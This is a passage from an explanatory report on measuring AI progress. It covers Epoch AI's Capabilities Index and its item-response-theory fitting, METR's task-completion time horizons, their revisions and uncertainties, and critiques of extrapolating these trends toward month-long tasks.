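The Rosetta Stone study gives WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which is 66% higher. On Epoch AI's current scale, which has a different zero, GPT-5's number is only 19% higher than GPT-4's.

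### Growth and extrapolation in the Rosetta Stone study

The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to match the observed scores as closely as possible. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so nothing in it required capability to rise steadily over time.

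Capability rose roughly in a straight line. Among models that set a new record on release, it grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers also refitted the statistical model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median growth was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

The choice of period affects estimated growth and the projection more than the choice of benchmarks does. The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier results are sparse. Including them lowers growth to 0.42 units a year and the projection for late 2028 from about 4.4 units to 3.8.

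As a backtest, the researchers fitted a line to data up to September 2024 and compared its predictions with the following year's data. The predictions were slightly too low. The researchers had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the small error is encouraging. But one test over one year is little support for a forecast three times as long.

A capability of 4.4 has no obvious meaning, so the researchers also related capability to the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete:

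time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives 181, which must be in minutes, or about three hours. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median R² of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

The study's main text converts its forecast of 0.55 units a year into a doubling time of around 5 months, but the 4 months given in a footnote is correct. Each year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so it doubles every 4.1 months. A 5-month doubling time would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval, and growth at the top of the interval would give 3.4 months. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 440-fold if it doubled every 4.1 months, compared with about 150-fold if it doubled every 5 months.

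The study also forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, or 11 weeks of 168 hours each, and 17 weeks for a capability of 4.5, so a tenth of a unit makes a large difference. A person working 40 hours a week would need 48 weeks to do the tasks at 4.4 and about 70 weeks at 4.5. The forecast therefore covers tasks that take a year or more of ordinary work, but it extends a line fitted to horizons of a few hours at most.

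### A test for acceleration

If AI systems start to speed up AI research, a capability index might show it early. The researchers tested this on artificial data with a known growth rate. When the rate of capability growth suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. When growth stayed steady, the method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

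This false alarm rate is high. Suppose 10% of periods contain a real acceleration and the method always detects it. Over 1,000 periods, the method would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. The researchers recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the values that Epoch AI used in September 2026:

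| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The two fixed models are 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI now finds for reasoning models.

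Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. With the slope and difficulty given above, a model at 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML, and the interval corresponds to scores of 84% to 92%.

The best models have since moved ahead of the trend line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line for that week was at 168, with an interval of 164 to 174, and would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

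One model at the edge of a 90% interval is weak evidence of a faster trend. Epoch AI had also changed its method early that month, so some of the gap may come from comparing a new score with an old trend line. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty. The method produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others.

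Perfect scores have infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI enters them as 99.9% in the new method. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the log-odds from 6.9 to 9.2. Models that qualify for the index keep all their scores, including perfect ones, so a benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still affect their positions.

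Epoch AI fits all models and tests jointly, so a model's score can change when it adds others, even if the method stays the same. Anyone extending the series should therefore download all the values on one date instead of collecting each model's score at its launch.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has adopted the method for its own models. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company began including an index in its system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) with Claude Mythos Preview. The cards show the results only as a plot, so the post's author had to read the values off it.

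The reference entry *Epoch AI* describes a dataset covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

METR based its November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on this version. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's latest system card, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Internal benchmarks have an advantage because a company can keep writing harder ones and never publish the questions. But outsiders cannot tell whether the newer tests differ from the older ones in a way that would change the trend's slope.

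### One number for many skills

The index assumes that a single number describes each model. This works better than one might expect. The Rosetta Stone formula predicted scores with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 on those with more than 25.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the general index. The second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

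Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the first two keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from the relevant tests alone. Lee gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's two-point lead on the general index therefore depends on how many tests of each kind Epoch AI includes. For a company choosing a model to write software, the software index is more relevant than the general one.

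How much each benchmark counts toward the index is partly accidental. Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but the Rosetta Stone study used average scores on each benchmark, because many developers publish only those. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much, even though models had answered no new ones.

Specialisation matters less for forecasting the general trend, as long as the mix of skills stays the same. If developers shift their effort from mathematics to office work before the benchmarks reflect the change, the index could slow even though the models are improving just as fast.

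### Does every benchmark follow the same curve?

The logistic curve is a convenient choice. The Rosetta Stone paper also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, and the two versions did about equally well on scores held back for testing.

Lewis's doubts about interval scales apply to this index too, but Lewis doesn't think this choice matters much for the overall picture. Replacing ECI scores with ranks gives nearly the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. Lewis objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why, on both chess puzzles and science questions, a rise from 22% to 37% should represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

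The spacing of the scale depends on the assumption that all benchmark curves share one shape. Suppose that three yearly models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We can relabel them 1, 4 and 9, relabel the difficulties in the same way, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every predicted score stays the same. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second, yet both fit the data equally well. Only the shared-shape assumption excludes the second scale. Without it, the scores give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

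Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion, and that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. This is a sensible way to use the scale, but the equal steps result from the model and are not something Epoch AI discovered.

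### Thin links between old and new models

A full table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores. The dataset has 1,324, so about four-fifths of the table is empty. Many models are therefore compared through chains of other models, as O and B were compared through A.

An error in a link affects everything beyond it. If an awkward prompt lowers A's score on the easier benchmark from 88% to 82%, the gap between A and that benchmark shrinks from 2 units to 1.5, and B appears 4.5 units above O instead of 5. Real links have this problem too, because Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions but takes other results from outside sources that may have used different prompts and tools for different models. Testing more models on both benchmarks would help average out such errors.

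The links between benchmarks are weakest at the start and end of the record. PaLM 2-L, a Google model from May 2023, has an interval from 106 to 127, a range equivalent to a year and a half of progress at the current pace. The newest benchmarks often have few high scores, so nearly all their data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The Rosetta Stone researchers think this causes their method to overestimate how difficult these tests are. The index is therefore less useful for predicting when models will start to solve the hardest tests.

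Benchmark designers also write tests with current models in mind, since a test that all models pass or all models fail is of little use. Developers may then train for the tests that attract attention. To check for this, the Rosetta Stone paper compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also could not detect training that raised scores on both kinds of benchmark without making models more useful.

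### Did capability growth accelerate in 2024?

The index began to rise faster in 2024. The Rosetta Stone researchers looked for a break in their data and found the best fit in April 2024, when growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they required to call it an acceleration. Including data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7.

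Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and reported that its growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI linked the faster growth to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.

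Its September 2026 analysis instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points higher, so part of the change in 2024 was a jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

Lewis thinks the benchmarks may have produced the acceleration. Developers and researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 on, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models do best. In the index, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks.

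Changing the tests in an index could change its trend. As a simplified example, suppose models gain a steady 2 units a year in reasoning and 0.5 in general knowledge. An index whose tests weight both skills equally gains 1.25 units a year. If newer tests are 90% reasoning, the index gains 1.85 units a year, so progress seems almost 50% faster although models are improving at the same rate as before in both skills.

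Item response theory can partly correct for this. When enough models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and those models differ from one another in the same way as successive generations do, the fit will attribute the larger gains to steeper benchmarks. But few models have been tested on both, and the fitting procedure that Epoch AI used until November also pulled the slopes towards each other. Lewis reports that without this pull, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the old ones instead of 1.5 times. If the true ratio is two and the fit uses 1.5, steady progress will appear to speed up by a third. That would be a serious distortion, but much less than the 90% speed-up Epoch AI reported, so the change in the mix of skills would have to account for much of the rest.

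Epoch AI's main defence is that other measures also accelerated. In its April comparison, the time horizon and a mathematics index sped up, and only WeirdML did not. Lewis replies that these measures could share the same fault. The mathematics index contains only one test from before 2024, and that test's slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the later tests. METR's tasks come from several collections, and Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so on Lewis's account it should show no acceleration.

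This pattern fits Lewis's explanation well, but WeirdML is only one short series. Epoch AI's explanation, that reasoning models improved most where developers could check answers automatically, predicts much the same pattern.

The evidence for slow progress before 2024 is weaker than the trend lines suggest. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models is fitted to ten models, and only GPT-4 dates from 2023. The interval around GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Moving the score to the bottom of that interval raises the line's slope from about 6 points a year to nearly 9, and leaving GPT-4 out raises it to nearly 11. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, almost as fast as reasoning models have improved since.

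So reasoning models probably aren't the whole explanation. The break in April 2024 also came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. New benchmarks could explain the early date, but so could reinforcement learning or better training data, which would have helped non-reasoning models as well.

One could test Lewis's explanation by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or by using a set of benchmarks with equal slopes on both sides of the break. Lewis expects the acceleration to weaken only slightly in the first test and to remain under a different curve, but would not take either result as proof. This is fair, since old benchmarks can share a bias too. Progress probably did speed up in 2024, but it is much less certain that the rate nearly doubled.

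The dispute matters less for a forecast of the next year or two than for judging how likely another break is. The reasoning-model line uses no data from before September 2024, so it would be the same if the earlier slow period were an artefact. But a forecaster can treat 2024 as an example of a new training method suddenly changing the pace only if growth really doubled that year. A forecaster who attributes the break to the tests should check which benchmarks Epoch AI has added since September before reading much into Fable 5.2's 174.

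## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

An ECI score of 174 means nothing outside the index. METR's time horizon expresses capability in minutes and hours of human work, which people can picture without knowing item response theory. As Second Thoughts explains, the measure assumes that a task that takes an expert an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. This lets METR put very different tests on one scale, from those easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to those that challenge models able to write complex programs.

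### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one person takes 30 minutes and another two hours, the task counts as one hour long.

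Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function.

METR chooses the h and α that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people took.

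Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, meaning that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is a 23% chance.

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

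The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3 doublings. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 99% horizon is 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

At its 50% horizon, a model may pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of passing each mixed task on any attempt, a second try raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%. If it had that chance on every task, a second try would raise the rate to 75%.

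The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### The 2025 study and later revisions

METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks from three collections. One had 66 small software steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds each. HCAST had longer problems in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and RE-Bench had machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

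In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. The new tasks explain some of the difference between the columns, since the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

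These are some of the horizons under version 1.1, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
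| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures for the first five models date from January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

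The last model METR added to its version 1.1 chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR put it at about 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, on 20 November, included tasks much longer than those in the original collection and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, close to the 131 days in the January figures.

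Others have estimated recent horizons indirectly. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to put the horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Like the Rosetta Stone forecast, that figure extends the link between capability scores and horizons well beyond the range METR could measure.

### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 can no longer measure the strongest models at the 50% level. To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and version 1.1 has few of those left for the strongest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had times from people who completed the task for 5 of those 31, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

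With so few hard tasks, the result depends on choices that made little difference to weaker models. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Treating it as passing every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | about 8 hours |
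| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |

Strangely, better results on short tasks would lower the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by sloping gently everywhere. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% earlier, but the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. An estimate of how a model handles a day's work therefore depends partly on its failures on tasks that take minutes.

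The drop from leaving out public tasks is due almost entirely to RE-Bench, which contributes five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate and treats the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

The same was true of the first study. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, so its horizon should apparently have been longer than 59 minutes. But the model failed every task that took two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from just 14 samples.

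In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to people who thought Mythos had "broken" the chart. He says it did so only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% and more at 95%. This is a good reason to follow the 80% horizon, which Naam gives as four hours for Mythos. But the 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the choice of curve than the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

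The longer tasks in the November update extend the range, but they haven't solved the problem. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

### A month of work as a target

Forecasters like to measure capability in time because the scale has a zero and no ceiling. They can also name a target before any model comes near it. Nobody knows what an ECI of 250 would mean, but most people have some idea of what a month's work is. Several forecasts of automated AI research use time horizons for this reason.

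A month of work is about 170 hours, 14 times the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 3.8 doublings:

| Doubling time | Date of a 170-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2028 |

The projected date for month-long tasks depends as much on the starting point as on the doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, the date is December 2027 if we start from the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, and August 2026, which has already passed, if we start from the high end. Defining a month as 730 calendar hours instead of 170 working hours adds two more doublings, or about nine months.

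A horizon of one month also means only a 50% chance of success on month-long tasks. With the slope from the worked example, reaching an 80% chance would take another 2.3 doublings, or until April 2028 on the middle estimate. Reaching 99% would take 7.7 doublings instead of 2.3, or until 2030. The 2030 date is especially doubtful because the curve doesn't account for a model's tendency to fail some easy tasks.

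A target in hours also doesn't specify the kind of work. METR says that 1,000 separate one-hour math problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guesses that by the end of the year AI agents will have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software tasks, if anyone can measure it. But Cotra also wonders whether the concept starts to break down for work that would take a person several weeks. A typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but companies divide month-long projects all the time. An agent that can split a project into pieces it handles reliably may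 therefore be able to finish a month's work without a month-long horizon. It would still need to divide the project well and notice when a piece has gone wrong, and few of METR's tasks test those skills.

### Differences between the people METR times

Human times are only rough measures of how long a task takes. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. About four people typically attempt each task, which averages out some of the error. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four.

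Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably make the strongest models' horizons too long. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam tend to include some lucky ones. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

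A different choice of people would change the times even more. METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project, much like new employees. On tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a regular engineer less than an hour. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is too small and biased to support the conclusions that others draw from the chart.

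This objection casts more doubt on the horizons than on their growth rate. If every task takes a tenth of the recorded time, every horizon shrinks to a tenth and the doubling time stays the same. A forecast of when the horizon will reach a given number of hours would then be too early by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the middle pace.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's standard calculation averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short if one person finishes it quickly. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

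ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would affect the measured growth rate. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 7.5 doublings. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, using equally skilled people throughout would have given 8.5 doublings and a 12% shorter doubling time. That would be a modest correction to the past trend, but the bias could be larger for month-long tasks, which few people would be able or willing to do.

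### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are "clean", meaning the instructions contain everything the worker needs and a program checks the result. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A task that a program can score tends to be less open-ended and to need less judgment. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few.

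METR found in its first study that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. So METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day.

The November update included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are rated "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But such grades only rank results and don't show how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

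Records of real work inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is more worrying for forecasters than the gap itself, because a constant gap only delays a forecast, while a growing one means the benchmark trend is too steep. However, harder assignments might explain some of the slow growth, and five months is a short record.

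METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be the right measure. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's finding that this time correlated poorly with AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found the same weak correlation across a broad range of paid work.

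### Exponential or S-shaped?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, from February 2026, disputes METR's curve rather than its tasks. Its simplest alternative is a single S-shaped curve for the horizon in minutes, which is steepest at its *inflection point*, halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens. When this curve was fitted to METR's leading models up to November 2025, its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. If the halfway point is about 100 minutes, the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

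This curve was typically off by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But when error is measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the newest models. An extra 10 minutes is a small error on a horizon of 173 minutes but would triple GPT-4's horizon. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The paper accepts that the comparison isn't fair.

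METR replies that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so slight changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. In its first study, an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a *hyperbolic* curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Later results have ruled out the single S-curve. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, on the original tasks, but the paper's list of models omits it. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval is above 200 minutes. The new tasks in version 1.1 can't explain this. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about five hours, a third of the figure for Mythos.

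The paper's main model is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and such a product can look exponential for years as long as a new component grows quickly while an older one levels off. In this model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

The two projections diverged only in July 2026. METR's November update counts against a plateau, but at four months per doubling, the exponential projection had doubled only about once since July, and a doubling is no larger than the usual error in a single horizon estimate. Several more months of results on the longer tasks should provide a much better test.

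The original exponential has not predicted well either, because it was too slow. A horizon of one hour in February 2025 that doubled every seven months would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly four times that. Doubling every four months would have given 8 hours, which is within the estimate's interval.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post that estimates growth at about tenfold a year, predicts that this faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

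### Does an exponential in hours mean exponential progress?

Lewis accepts that horizons have grown exponentially but doubts that capability has. As a task gets harder for people, the time they need may rise exponentially. An adult can recall a multiplication fact in a second but might need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. A doctoral student could answer it in an hour or so, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics than the adult.

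Psychologists often model completion time as a product of two factors, one for the person's ability and one for the task's difficulty. If each extra unit of difficulty doubles human time, an AI model that gains one unit a year will double its horizon every year. The exponential growth would then come from how people slow down on harder tasks, even though the model improved steadily. A task's length would also depend on who was timed, since a two-hour task would take a more able group one hour.

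Lewis's example is the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this one upgrade, a gain of 426 minutes, would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade is an advance of 1.3, compared with 9.2 between GPT-3.5, whose horizon was half a minute, and Opus 4.5. The second comparison is far more believable. Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its interval is so wide. With 80% horizons, the gain in minutes is only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But exponential growth produces many similar examples, such as the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5.

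Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a raw score about 6 percentage points higher on METR's tasks, or about 14 more tasks out of 228. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results without converting it into time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The same progress is therefore linear when measured as ability and exponential when measured in hours, and we cannot tell from the data which measure describes capability better.

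Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all twelve measures they used.

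*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results, fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and uses the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. These predictions could provide time horizons without the expense of timing people, but they would be wrong wherever the true relation departs from the line.

Horizons are still useful despite Lewis's argument. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much to them, regardless of how much its ability has changed. The trend in hours is also all someone needs to forecast when AI will complete month-long software tasks. But that forecast depends on how difficulty rises with task length beyond the longest tasks METR has used. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If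 it flattens there, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon could jump from a few days to a month with only a small gain in ability. If it steepens, the horizon will take longer to double even if models keep improving at the same pace.

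## Keeping measurements comparable from year to year

A month after releasing version 1.1 of its tasks, METR (2026) described that version in a progress report as nearly saturated. In November it added longer tasks. Anyone who draws one trend line through all these results assumes that an hour on the new tasks means the same as an hour on the old ones.

### What a score depends on

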